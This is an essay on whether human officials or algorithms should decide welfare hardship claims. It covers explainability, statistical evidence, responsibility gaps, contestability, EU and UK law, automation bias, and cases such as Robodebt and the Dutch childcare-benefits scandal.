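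Supporters of algorithms argue that an algorithm's decisions are easier to explain than a person's. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that people must choose what an algorithm predicts, which data it learns from and which facts about each person it uses. If the law makes institutions keep records of these choices, investigators can examine them. Investigators can also rerun the algorithm with one fact in a file changed, which they cannot do with an official's judgement. They might find that the claimant would have scored 0.66 if she had not spent her savings.

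Asking the official may not help much, because people often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards without knowing it. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. An official influenced by dislike of the claimant's manner might likewise believe that the decision was based on the claimant's savings.

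The philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues suspect a double standard in demands for transparency from algorithms. When people ask a judge to explain a ruling, they expect her to mention her reasons and aims, not the activity of her neurons, so it seems unfair to demand an account of every weight in a neural network. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply that algorithms should sometimes meet a higher standard of transparency than people. One good reason is that people know roughly how other people go wrong, whereas algorithms can fail in ways nobody expects. The legal philosopher John Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, cites a system that seemed to distinguish pictures of wolves from huskies but relied on whether there was snow in the picture. A person who sorted the same pictures correctly would almost certainly have looked at the animals. People need more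 detail about the machine because they lack the knowledge of it that they already have about each other.

The opacity of human minds doesn't justify opacity in machines. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, accepts that human and AI judges may both be black boxes, but points out that human judges have to give reasons. She cites Katherine Strandburg's view that institutions require reasons because people are inscrutable and prone to bias and error. Even an insincere reason gives the claimant something to contest. If the reason in the letter is that she spent her savings, she can answer that she spent them on moving her father.

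The supporters of algorithms have the better case on explanation alone, but it depends on the department keeping the records and the vendor opening them, and many offices lack these arrangements. Tasioulas notes that companies may withhold an explanation as their intellectual property, and that an expert's explanation may mean nothing to an ordinary citizen. The investigator's experiment with the savings partly avoids the second problem, because a claimant can understand its result without understanding the network.

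### Accounts that are openly incomplete

The philosopher Judith Butler denies that people can fully explain themselves, whereas all these writers treat a full explanation as something a person or a machine might ideally give. Other people, and a language and customs we did not choose, formed us before we could remember, so everyone's account of themselves is, in Butler's words quoted by Amoore, "haunted by that for which I have no definitive story". For Butler, ethics begins from this limit. People who know they cannot fully account for themselves have reason to be careful about what they claim and patient with the gaps in what others say.

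Amoore thinks that algorithms have the same limit. She suggests that accountability would be better if it gathered partial accounts from everyone involved instead of looking for one person who sees everything. Her example is again Richard Feynman, who investigated the *Challenger* disaster. When he asked why the engineers' doubts had not reached senior managers, he learned that the organisation protected its leaders by keeping them uninformed, because managers who had not heard the truth could not later lie about it to Congress. Feynman objected when the commission added a recommendation that commended NASA, and his findings appeared as an appendix of "personal observations".

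In the hardship office, the official might say that she saw only a score and did not telephone. The engineer might say that the old files never recorded who else lived in the flat, and the manager that the budget allowed 0.60. None of them knows the whole story, but a claimant who heard all three would learn that nobody had considered her father, which is more useful than a confident letter from one of them.

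Somebody still has to collect these accounts, and people can easily use "my view is only partial" as an excuse. The approach also helps explain a decision but does not justify it. If the claimant learned exactly how everyone had contributed to the refusal, she would still not know whether it was right.

### Reasons that did the work

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks people should evaluate an AI judge by its results. If its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers as well as human judges' opinions do, he would allow it to decide cases. It would have to state reasons that support its ruling, but these need not be the reasons that produced the ruling.

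Tasioulas thinks this leaves out part of the rule of law. He defends a modest version of that ideal, which requires, among other things, clear, public and stable laws, and officials who apply the laws the state has announced. People can then take the law into account when they decide how to act. He thinks the main value of this is respect for their ability to weigh reasons for themselves, and that an official shows this respect by reaching a decision *because* the law supports it, not just by reaching one that happens to match the law.

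Tasioulas illustrates the difference with Lex Machina, a system that predicts the outcome of American patent cases from facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. It reportedly predicts better than patent lawyers do. If a court used it to decide cases, a truthful explanation of a ruling might include the claimant's law firm but nothing about patents. A second system could add an opinion full of patent law, but Tasioulas compares such reasons to fool's gold because they had no effect on the decision. He takes little comfort from Sunstein's claim that algorithms are in some ways less of a black box than people, since a transparent system may still decide for the wrong kind of reason.

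The hardship office could easily give convincing but false explanations. Suppose it uses a language model to turn each score into a courteous letter, and the claimant reads that caring for a parent is not exceptional. The model that scored her had no field for parents, so her father's illness played no part in the decision. She would wrongly believe that somebody had weighed it, and she may waste her time disputing that supposed judgement.

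People can also give reasons that had no effect on their decisions, as Cox's judge did when he tossed a coin and left it out of his opinion. Some algorithms meet Tasioulas's requirement, and he accepts that systems running on rules written in ordinary language might do so. A rule set that refuses everyone with less than eight weeks of arrears refuses them for that reason. The useful distinction is whether a process's stated reasons affect the result, and they do in some human and some machine decisions but not in others.

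### What a score shows about one person

A score may also be the wrong kind of evidence for a judgement about an individual. *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making* (Holm, 2023) starts from a well-known puzzle about 100 prisoners in a yard, 99 of whom kill a guard. Nobody knows which prisoner took no part. Hank was in the yard, so he is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, but few people would convict him on that basis. Most would convict him on the word of an eyewitness who is right 95 per cent of the time, even though the testimony alone makes his guilt less probable than the statistic does.

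Philosophers disagree about why. One suggestion is that the eyewitness would probably not have named Hank if he were innocent, whereas the figure of 99 in 100 would be the same whatever he had done. Lara Buchak connects the puzzle with blame. Suppose someone steals a phone from a room that held only Jake and Barbara, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The probability that Jake took it is then about 91 per cent. It would be absurd to blame him at 91 per cent strength, because how much we blame someone depends on how serious the act was, not on how likely it is that they did it. To blame him at all, we first have to be justified in believing that he took the phone, and a fact about men in general does not justify that belief.

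Holm argues that decisions about loans, medical examinations and other resources work the same way. If people deserve a resource because they have a certain property, whoever allocates it should be justified in believing that each recipient has that property. A score only shows how common the property was among people with similar records.

The claimant's score of 0.58 is an especially poor basis for telling her that her hardship is not exceptional. If the model is well calibrated, past officials would have paid 58 of every 100 claimants with records like hers, but the office refuses all 100. It can justify the threshold as a way to stay within its budget, but the score is no reason to believe that any one of these claimants falls outside the rule. If anything, it is evidence that each of them falls within it.

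David Enoch and his colleagues object that evidence matters because it helps courts avoid mistakes. They ask whether a parent would want her children tried by courts that convict only on the kind of evidence philosophers approve of, or by courts that are less strict about evidence but convict fewer innocent people. They think she would choose the second. Holm answers that a procedure has to be legitimate as well as accurate, but he does not think this always rules out using an algorithm. Where eye specialists are scarce, it may be right to let an algorithm decide which diabetic patients see one, as long as the health service openly defends the choice. The parent's choice is a serious difficulty for anyone who would accept many more wrongful refusals for the sake of better evidence.

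Holm's argument also applies to fewer algorithms than it may seem to. A rule set that checks the claimant's bank statement uses evidence about her, and a language model that reads her letter can do so too. An official who refuses her because people who spend their savings are usually careless makes the same mistake as the office that relies on the score. A doctor who knows that a patient has a 58 per cent risk of a stroke knows something worth acting on, so Susienka goes too far when she writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". It is more convincing to claim only that a statistic about similar people is not enough by itself to justify a verdict on one of them.

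### Standing behind the answer

Even a well-justified decision may lack something if no person made it. A human judge can commit herself to a ruling as the correct application of the law, and the parties can then treat her as answerable for it. Tasioulas thinks this has value in itself, which is why a litigant who loses may still be glad that a judge heard the case and took responsibility for the result. He takes seriously a remark by the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would choose the algorithm herself. She said that the offenders she works with prefer a human judge even when they know that a human might make more errors.

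The designers of a system also answer for it, and Tasioulas accepts that this is important. But they answer to everyone the system affects for how it works in general, while the official who decides a claim answers to the claimant for that particular decision.

Susienka reaches a similar conclusion through the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect people are owed simply as persons. A judge who sentences someone to life imprisonment has to endorse that sentence for that person, understanding what it will do to them, and cannot do this by reading out a result. Susienka wants someone to bear this moral weight, which is separate from sanction because nobody should be punished for a correct decision. She adds that judges who have to apply a law in person keep asking whether it is a good law, and that citizens who leave grave decisions to machines may stop feeling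 responsible for their society.

A claimant may never notice whether an official agonised over her file, because the letter looks the same either way. Tasioulas also leaves open how many extra errors would be acceptable in return for a decision that a person answers for. Someone facing eviction might accept a slightly higher risk of a wrongful refusal in return for being heard, but probably not a much higher one. The office could ask claimants how much extra risk they would accept, since they would bear it.

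In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira argues against requiring decision-makers always to understand what they are acting on. A child who avoids a hot stove only because her parents told her to is just as safe as one who understands burns. Patients follow medical advice they could not justify, and courts sometimes adopt another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning. Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour and argues that it lets people achieve far more than if they relied only on what they understand. On this view, a bank manager can reasonably approve loans on an algorithm's advice without knowing why it recommends one applicant over another.

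The argument assumes that the process works, and Ferreira thinks we can judge an inscrutable process only by its results. The hardship office can do that for arrears, but it has no independent results to show which hardships are exceptional. Ferreira also acknowledges that people who rely on a process they don't understand can't tell when it is going wrong. Some systems for diagnosing skin cancer turned out to associate cancer with rulers in the photographs, because doctors more often place a ruler beside a lesion that worries them.

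Ferreira holds the people who design and use an algorithm accountable for choosing its data, goal and role. They can justify the system by defending those choices, which may be all a claimant needs when the only question is whether she is eight weeks in arrears. If the rule requires someone to judge her circumstances, justifying the system does not justify the decision to refuse her. The case for human deciders is strongest here, provided that the official has actually made the judgement.

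### Whom to sanction

The debate about sanction began with machines whose behaviour their makers could not predict. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that manufacturers and operators are traditionally responsible for what a machine does, but that nobody can predict what a machine will do if it keeps learning. He thought it unfair to hold them responsible for what they could not foresee, so society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. He considered whether to blame the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself, rejected all three, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

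The hardship model is much more predictable. It does not change after delivery, and the department could have foreseen that a database with no field for sick parents would lead to some wrongful refusals, even if it could not have said which ones. Sceptics about responsibility gaps often compare such cases with drunk driving. The driver may have no control at the moment of the crash, but we blame him because he chose to drink. A department that buys a model without testing what it leaves out is in a similar position.

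Sanctions can also serve some of their purposes without blame. Employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes, and the law could make a department compensate everyone whom its model wrongly refuses, whether or not anyone was careless. The claimant would get redress, but she might still feel that nobody had taken responsibility for what happened to her, which is a loss of answerability.

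In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) go further and argue that there is something good about a responsibility gap. In their main example, which closely resembles the hardship case, a government must choose whether people or an AI system will decide who receives financial aid, and both would make the same number and kinds of errors. If people decide, some applicants will wrongly go without money and some officials will be responsible for wronging them. If the system decides, some applicants will still wrongly go without money, but no official will be responsible for wronging them.

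Being responsible for a wrong is bad for the official partly because it may lead to guilt, blame or dismissal. But Mainz and colleagues think it is also bad in itself. They imagine a parent who hears that her daughter Anna and another person, Dora, are in hospital after a fight. One attacked and the other only defended herself, but nobody will ever find out who attacked whom. The parent should still hope that Anna was not the attacker. If that is right, sparing people responsibility for wrongs makes their lives go better even when they would never have faced any consequences.

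One objection is that automation also prevents officials from doing good. Mainz and colleagues reply that doing wrong counts for more than doing good. They compare a recruiter who assesses two applications correctly with one who assesses three correctly and rejects a fourth applicant out of racism. If each right decision were worth 10 and each wrong one −10, both recruiters would score 20, yet anyone would rather be the first. But this preference may come from concern for the rejected applicant. And if an official decides 94 claims in 100 correctly, each of her six mistakes would have to outweigh nearly 16 correct decisions before she would be better off not deciding. Many of the six would also be honest mistakes, which hardly count against her morally in the way that racism would.

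Mainz and colleagues claim only that a gap is one reason to automate, which other reasons may outweigh. They list some of these, including the need to compensate victims and to prevent the next error. Their argument shows that blame is bad for the people who bear it, but it gives the claimant no reason to prefer the machine, since the person spared blame is the official.

### A signature on the refusal

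Many institutions try to close the gap by having a person approve each result. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. A minister could do the same for the hardship model, which would give the public somebody to remove from office. She could not explain the score of 0.58 or justify the refusal, so the arrangement would only provide someone to punish. It would at least be fair to her, because she had a choice and could withdraw the model.

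A junior official who signs refusals usually has little control over the decisions but can still be blamed for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position moral crumple zones, because they take the blame and so protect the technology and its owners, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which investigators put much of the blame on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

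In a passage that Susienka quotes, Karen Yeung warns that the people who supervise automated decisions may become "largely totemic humans". They have only partial control, are reluctant to intervene, and make convenient scapegoats. An official who approves forty refusals an hour has 90 seconds for each. If the claimant loses her flat and a newspaper reports it, the department can discipline the official for failing to check. That would satisfy a demand for punishment but leave the threshold and the missing field unchanged. The official could cite the score but would have no reasons of her own to give.

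A human signature on a decision may even make the public less demanding. Crootof cites a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, but adding human oversight removed the difference. An office could therefore gain public trust by adding a reviewer who never changes a decision.

The official's signature would only provide someone to blame unless she had the claimant's letter as well as the score, enough time to read it, and the authority to pay without having to defend herself to a manager. She would also have to write the reasons for a refusal herself. At 15 minutes a claim she could decide four an hour instead of forty. An office that could not afford ten times as many officials might let the model approve payments and send only the likely refusals to a person, because few claimants need a person to take responsibility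 for an approval. The manager who set the threshold would still have to answer for it, since an official reading one file cannot justify a threshold that applies to every claim.

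## How a decision can be reviewed and overturned

To overturn a refusal she thinks is wrong, the hardship claimant must know that the office has made a decision and that she can dispute it. She also needs the reasons for the decision and evidence that lets her test them. Someone with the power to change the result must look at her claim, and the correction must come before her landlord evicts her. Ideally, the office also corrects other refusals it made for the same bad reason. A challenge can fail at any of these points, whether a person or a model made the decision.

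### Where challenges break down

American courts have long treated notice as a constitutional right. The lecture slides *contestability and law* cite *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court upheld John Kelly's complaint that New York City had stopped his welfare payments without a full hearing. *Challenging the Machine*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, applies the same principle to government AI and says that people must get notice they can understand and a chance to object that suits their circumstances. In practice, people often get much less. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social-media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's moderation. Platforms often gave them no instructions for appealing, and some users complained that nobody replied.

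A claimant's challenge can fail even when she has had proper notice and a clear explanation. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She understands the decision, but she cannot check the score or find out what would have changed it. Stewart sorts failed challenges into five kinds, all of which could occur in the hardship office.

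| What goes wrong | In the hardship office | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The letter says only that the claim has failed | A duty to give reasons |
| Explanation without evidence | The letter gives the score of 0.58, but nobody will show her the data behind it | Access to the data and a way to test the score |
| Evidence without a forum | She can prove that the file omits her father, but the office hears no appeals | A right of appeal |
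| Forum without standards | The appeal officer can decide as he pleases | Published criteria and past decisions |
| Standards without a remedy | The officer agrees with her, but nobody pays her | A duty to correct the decision |

The reviewer also has to decide whether the claimant's hardship is exceptional. If he checks only whether the model processed the recorded facts correctly, he will confirm the 0.58. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends that automated criteria should never displace the criteria in the law, and that people should be able to raise relevant factors the system left out. The illness of the claimant's father would then count as evidence, even though the database has no field for it.

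Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions in addition to general regulation of AI. They distinguish laws that specify the details of a challenge, such as deadlines, from laws that say only that people may contest a decision. They also distinguish laws that provide only a procedure from those that also give people substantive grounds for a challenge. The US Fair Credit Billing Act, one of their case studies, sets deadlines for disputing a credit-card charge and lists the billing errors that qualify. A bare right to contest would leave the hardship office free to design the process to suit itself. Detailed rules are more useful to a claimant without a lawyer, because she can see when the office has broken one, but a closed list of grounds may not include hers.

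### Getting the evidence

Stewart also examined how often challenges succeed, using 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. In the finished cases, challengers won 101 of 109 when they obtained some evidence about the system and 1 of 11 when they obtained none.

This large difference does not show that challengers win because they have access to evidence. Stewart acknowledges that challengers with strong claims and good lawyers are more likely to obtain evidence and might have won anyway. Another 17 cases without access were still in progress, and if the challengers won all of them, the success rate without access would rise from 9 to 64 per cent. Stewart also coded every case alone, and in borderline cases counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with good cases can usually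 do.

Evidence is not always enough either. In six cases about online platforms, the challengers had full access but lost every time, because a US law known as Section 230 protects platforms from many claims about what their users post. Similarly, if only rent arrears counted under the regulation, the hardship claimant could prove everything about her father and still lose.

People can sometimes gather evidence about a decision by experiment. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that software used by iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, rejected older applicants, and that one applicant got an interview after reapplying with a later date of birth. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. Stewart wants the people affected, and not only investigators, to have a right to run such tests by submitting altered inputs, without seeing inside the model. Some people might use the tests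 to learn what to put on the form, so in high-risk fields Stewart would give access only through licensed representatives.

These tests can vary only the model's inputs. The claimant could not learn from them why the office left out sick parents, or whether anyone had warned it. She needs the kind of records that Cobbe and colleagues recommend. They point out that the fault often lies outside the model, for instance in the purpose the office chose for it. The relevant records may be the minutes of a meeting, an impact assessment or the contract with the supplier. Whether a challenge is possible at all can depend on the contract. In an Australian case they cite, an applicant could not find out how an automated system calculated rent subsidies, because the system was a third party's intellectual property.

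Offices may fail to keep such records because nobody realises they will matter, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". They also warn against recording and disclosing everything, because an office can hide one important page among thousands. A reviewer may need little information. For example, a judge checking whether the office had considered everything relevant could find from the list of inputs that nobody had considered the father's illness, without understanding how the model works.

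Even good records are of little use to people who cannot afford help. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in or with public defence in the United States about software that prosecutors use as evidence, such as facial recognition and DNA analysis. The defenders struggled to find experts, and had to persuade judges and jurors who were inclined to trust the software. Jin and Salehi cite a 2019 report that some defenders in New Orleans had so many cases that they could spend only seven minutes on each client. When a judge did allow a defender to examine a tool closely, prosecutors or software companies sometimes withdrew the evidence. This helped that defendant, but the tool went unexamined and prosecutors could still use it in other cases.

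### Explanations that are too exact

Esposito (2021) warns in *Transparency versus explanation* that a more detailed explanation can make a decision harder to dispute. She complains that the machine has to explain "too much, and too precisely". Judges' legal reasons are usually open to more than one reasonable reading, so the losing party can argue for a different one. An algorithm's explanation describes formal steps. A claimant can show that one of the steps contains a mistake but has no interpretation to dispute, because the machine did not interpret anything.

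Esposito builds on Hildebrandt's view that the ambiguity of legal language protects people. Suppose an official writes to the claimant that "caring for a parent is not in itself exceptional". She can reply that she has also lost half her working hours, so her case involves more than care. If the letter instead lists her arrears, her savings and the weight of each, she can only check the figures.

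Stewart, by contrast, welcomes exact scores because people can test them. Each is right about a different part of the claim. If the claimant disputes how many weeks of rent she owes, she needs the exact figure, and a vague letter would protect only the office. But when the dispute is over what "exceptional" means, a page of figures can make an open question look settled. The office could give her the figures it used and, separately, a statement of how it reads the rule, from someone prepared to defend that reading.

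Esposito also thought that machines had difficulty producing ambiguous explanations. This point is much weaker now that language models can easily write a letter with several possible readings. But Tasioulas's objection to ornamental reasons implies that the ambiguity would help the claimant only if the letter described what had actually led to the refusal.

### The law in 2026

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where the person has explicitly consented or where a law authorises it. In the contract and consent cases, people have at least the right to demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions, as a welfare law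 might, must provide suitable safeguards.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed a loophole in Article 22 in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman before a lender refused her credit, and it argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an office probably could not avoid Article 22 by having an official approve forty refusals an hour.

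In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile-phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that had produced the result. Telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but giving her a copy of the formula would not. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator has to see the information and weigh the competing interests. The judgment gives people part of what Stewart wants, although they still have to rely on the company's account rather than run their own tests.

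The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess whether people qualify for public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay alert to the risk of over-reliance and override them. Under Article 86, people harmed by a decision have a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in it, even if an official also took part.

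*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, so claimants would probably struggle to rely on it before December 2027.

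The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automation by replacing the general restriction in the UK version of Article 22. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, including data about health, so if the hardship office added a field for sick parents, it could find it harder to automate its refusals. Unless it also brought back a human decision-maker, the office would then have a reason to leave out the fact that matters most to the claimant.

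California's 2026 measure on AI in employment bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to dismiss a worker. Like Article 22, it covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an employer can avoid the ban by having a manager approve the dismissal. The UK Act uses a better test, which is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". Whether the manager or official protects anyone still depends on how often people notice a machine's mistakes.

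### How well people check machines

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies. Some ban solely automated decisions, while others tell officials to use their discretion or require their involvement to be meaningful. Green found that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and concluded that the policies can do harm by making faulty systems look safe. He argues that a government body should have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works in tests. The public or its representatives should then decide whether to accept the system.

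Experiments support much of his pessimism. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but a wrong suggestion still reduced their accuracy from 82 to 46 per cent.

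People may defer to advice in general rather than to machines in particular. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, in which participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. Civil servants who took part after a national benefits scandal did not do this, perhaps because the scandal had made them more careful.

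The design of the reviewer's job also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. Officials who must write a justification every time they depart from a score may likewise accept more wrong scores. This is an argument for requiring as much work to confirm a refusal as to reverse it.

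Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to do better where people outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI outperformed people. Human review may therefore help most in the cases an office had the least reason to automate.

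In most of these experiments, people see a machine's answer while they form their own. Someone hearing an appeal is in a better position, because the claimant has given them a reason to doubt the answer and perhaps a new fact.

Appeals often succeed, but few people make them. KFF, an American health-policy organisation, studied private Medicare plans, which often require approval before treatment. In 2023 patients and doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the refusals they appealed. In the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces, people appealed against fewer than 1 per cent of denied claims, and insurers reversed 44 per cent of the denials appealed. In Britain, fewer than one in ten decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, have led to a tribunal appeal. Claimants have recently won about two-thirds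 of the appeals that reached a hearing.

A high success rate among appeals suggests that some people with good cases give up too soon. It does not mean that most other refusals were wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Insurers and welfare agencies use both human and automated decisions and rarely publish separate results, so the figures do not show whether people appeal more against human decisions than automated ones.

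### Three failures of review

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison. The judge had seen a report from the COMPAS software that rated him a high risk. Loomis could check his own answers to the questionnaire, but the software's maker treated its scoring method as a trade secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court said that a score must not be the determining factor in a sentence, then found that it had not been in his case. His challenge failed for lack of evidence. Nobody showed that the software had misjudged him, and the company's secrecy and the judges' acceptance of it prevented him from finding out whether it had.

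Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, people could win appeals against their debts without stopping the mistake that created them. From 2015 the government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their annual income from tax records, which it often spread evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months, lost her job and then claimed benefits for the rest of the year. The calculation gave her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and so produced a debt she did not owe. The department then expected her to disprove it. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues instead that whoever operates a system should have to show that its decision was fair.

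Some Australians appealed, and tribunal members set aside debts of this kind from 2017. The department usually did not challenge those rulings in a higher court, but it kept using the same method on everyone else. It conceded a case in the Federal Court only in November 2019, and the next year the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. Review failed because each correct ruling helped only the person who had appealed. Officials and ministers had chosen an unlawful method, and the software applied it as designed, on a scale that staff could not have matched.

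In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the reviewers made the same mistake as the tax authority. The authority made tens of thousands of parents repay their childcare benefits, often in full and over small errors such as a missing document. A risk model helped select whom to investigate, and it treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that officials reviewed the applications the model flagged without being told why it had flagged them. But people had written and applied the rule that ruined these families, and parents who went to court usually lost because the highest administrative court accepted the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

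Both countries had appeals and human judges throughout, so their experience suggests that the existence of human review is not enough reason to rely on it. It also counts against blaming the software alone, since a department with enough staff could have applied either rule by hand.

### Ten thousand decisions

A defender of human judgement may still argue that people's errors are easier to correct. Whether this makes up for a higher error rate depends on how many errors are made and how many are corrected. Suppose officials and an algorithm each decide the same 10,000 claims. The officials get 15 per cent wrong, people appeal against 20 per cent of those errors, and reviewers correct 60 per cent of the errors appealed. The algorithm gets 8 per cent wrong, but people appeal against 5 per cent of its errors, and reviewers correct 30 per cent of those.

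| | Officials | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,500 | 800 |
| Errors that people appeal against | 300 | 40 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 180 | 12 |
| Errors that remain | 1,320 | 788 |

Reviewers correct 12 per cent of the officials' errors and only 1.5 per cent of the algorithm's, yet the algorithm leaves 532 fewer people with a wrong decision. For the officials to do better, reviewers would have to correct more than about 47 per cent of their errors (1 − 788 ÷ 1,500). If reviewers saw only 20 per cent of those errors, even correcting all of them would leave 1,200, compared with the algorithm's 788. If reviewers still corrected 60 per cent of the errors they saw, about 79 per cent of the people whom officials had wronged would have to appeal to match the algorithm.

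The rates are invented, and the result depends on the difference between 15 and 8 per cent. If officials erred in 8.5 per cent of cases, they would make 850 errors, and 748 would remain after review, fewer than with the algorithm. Better appeals can therefore outweigh a small difference in accuracy but not a large one.

The office could also improve the process for appealing the algorithm's decisions. If people challenged the algorithm's errors as often as they challenge officials' errors, and reviewers corrected the same share, only 704 errors would remain. A manager overlooks this option if they only compare an accurate algorithm whose decisions can't be reviewed with careless officials whose errors can be corrected.

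The sum is also incomplete. People the office wrongly pays have no reason to appeal, so most errors in their favour go uncorrected. Reviewers also sometimes overturn correct decisions. And the table does not count an error that a reviewer corrects after eight months, although the claimant may have lost her flat in the meantime.

### What a challenge is worth in itself

People value appeals for more than reducing errors. If the office abolished them because a more accurate model had become available, many people would object, and they would have some good reasons.

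If the rules entitle a claimant to a payment, she is still owed it however low the error rate is. If she appeals, the office has to consider her claim and may find that it owes her the money.

If a claim is undecidable, its refusal may contain no error, but a challenge can still be useful. The claimant can make the office explain how it understands "exceptional hardship" and defend that understanding to somebody independent. This gives her some influence over a rule that other people would otherwise settle without her, which defenders of undecidability can reasonably value. But she has more influence when an office scores every claim and gives each refused claimant a proper hearing than when officials refuse her without appeal.

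The value of a hearing also depends on whether it can change the decision. If reviewers confirm every refusal, the office has wasted the claimant's time and perhaps persuaded her to accept an injustice. People also don't benefit equally from a right to appeal. In the submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied, respondents asked for support for people with little money or education, and some wanted representatives or groups to be able to bring challenges. One also argued that victims should not bear the whole burden of contesting decisions.

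At the rates in the example, a society that chose officials over the algorithm only because their decisions were easier to dispute would leave 532 more people with wrong decisions. Few of them would think that fair. They would have a stronger complaint if the office could have used the algorithm and still offered the same hearing.

### When one appeal corrects the rule

The calculation so far assumes that each successful appeal helps one person. Suppose that 400 of the algorithm's 800 errors have the same cause, the missing field for sick parents. At the rates in the example, reviewers would correct 6 of the 400. If one of those appeals leads the office to add the field and reopen every refusal it affected, the other 394 people also get the right decision, and 394 of the original 800 errors remain. To leave as few errors, officials would need about 74 per cent of their own to be corrected.

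Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled people received. In *Ledgerwood* (2017), some of them challenged this method and won because the state had adopted it without proper notice. The ruling concerned the method itself, so it could also protect people who had never gone to court.

Appeals are much more likely to expose common faults than rare ones. Each wrongly refused person in the example has a 1.5 per cent chance of appealing and winning. If their chances are independent, the chance that none of the 400 succeeds is about 0.2 per cent, but it rises to about 74 per cent if a fault affects only 20 people. An office that waits for appeals will therefore tend to miss faults that affect small groups, including people with unusual illnesses or families. It could find more of these faults by checking a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

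Correcting the rule for everyone can also spread a mistake. If a reviewer wrongly concludes that savings never matter, one appeal decision could change thousands of payments. An office should test such a change on old files before adopting it, and keep a way to undo it.

A correction can spread faster through a model than through officials, but Robodebt shows that this does not happen by itself. Someone with the authority to act has to notice that several appeals have the same cause.

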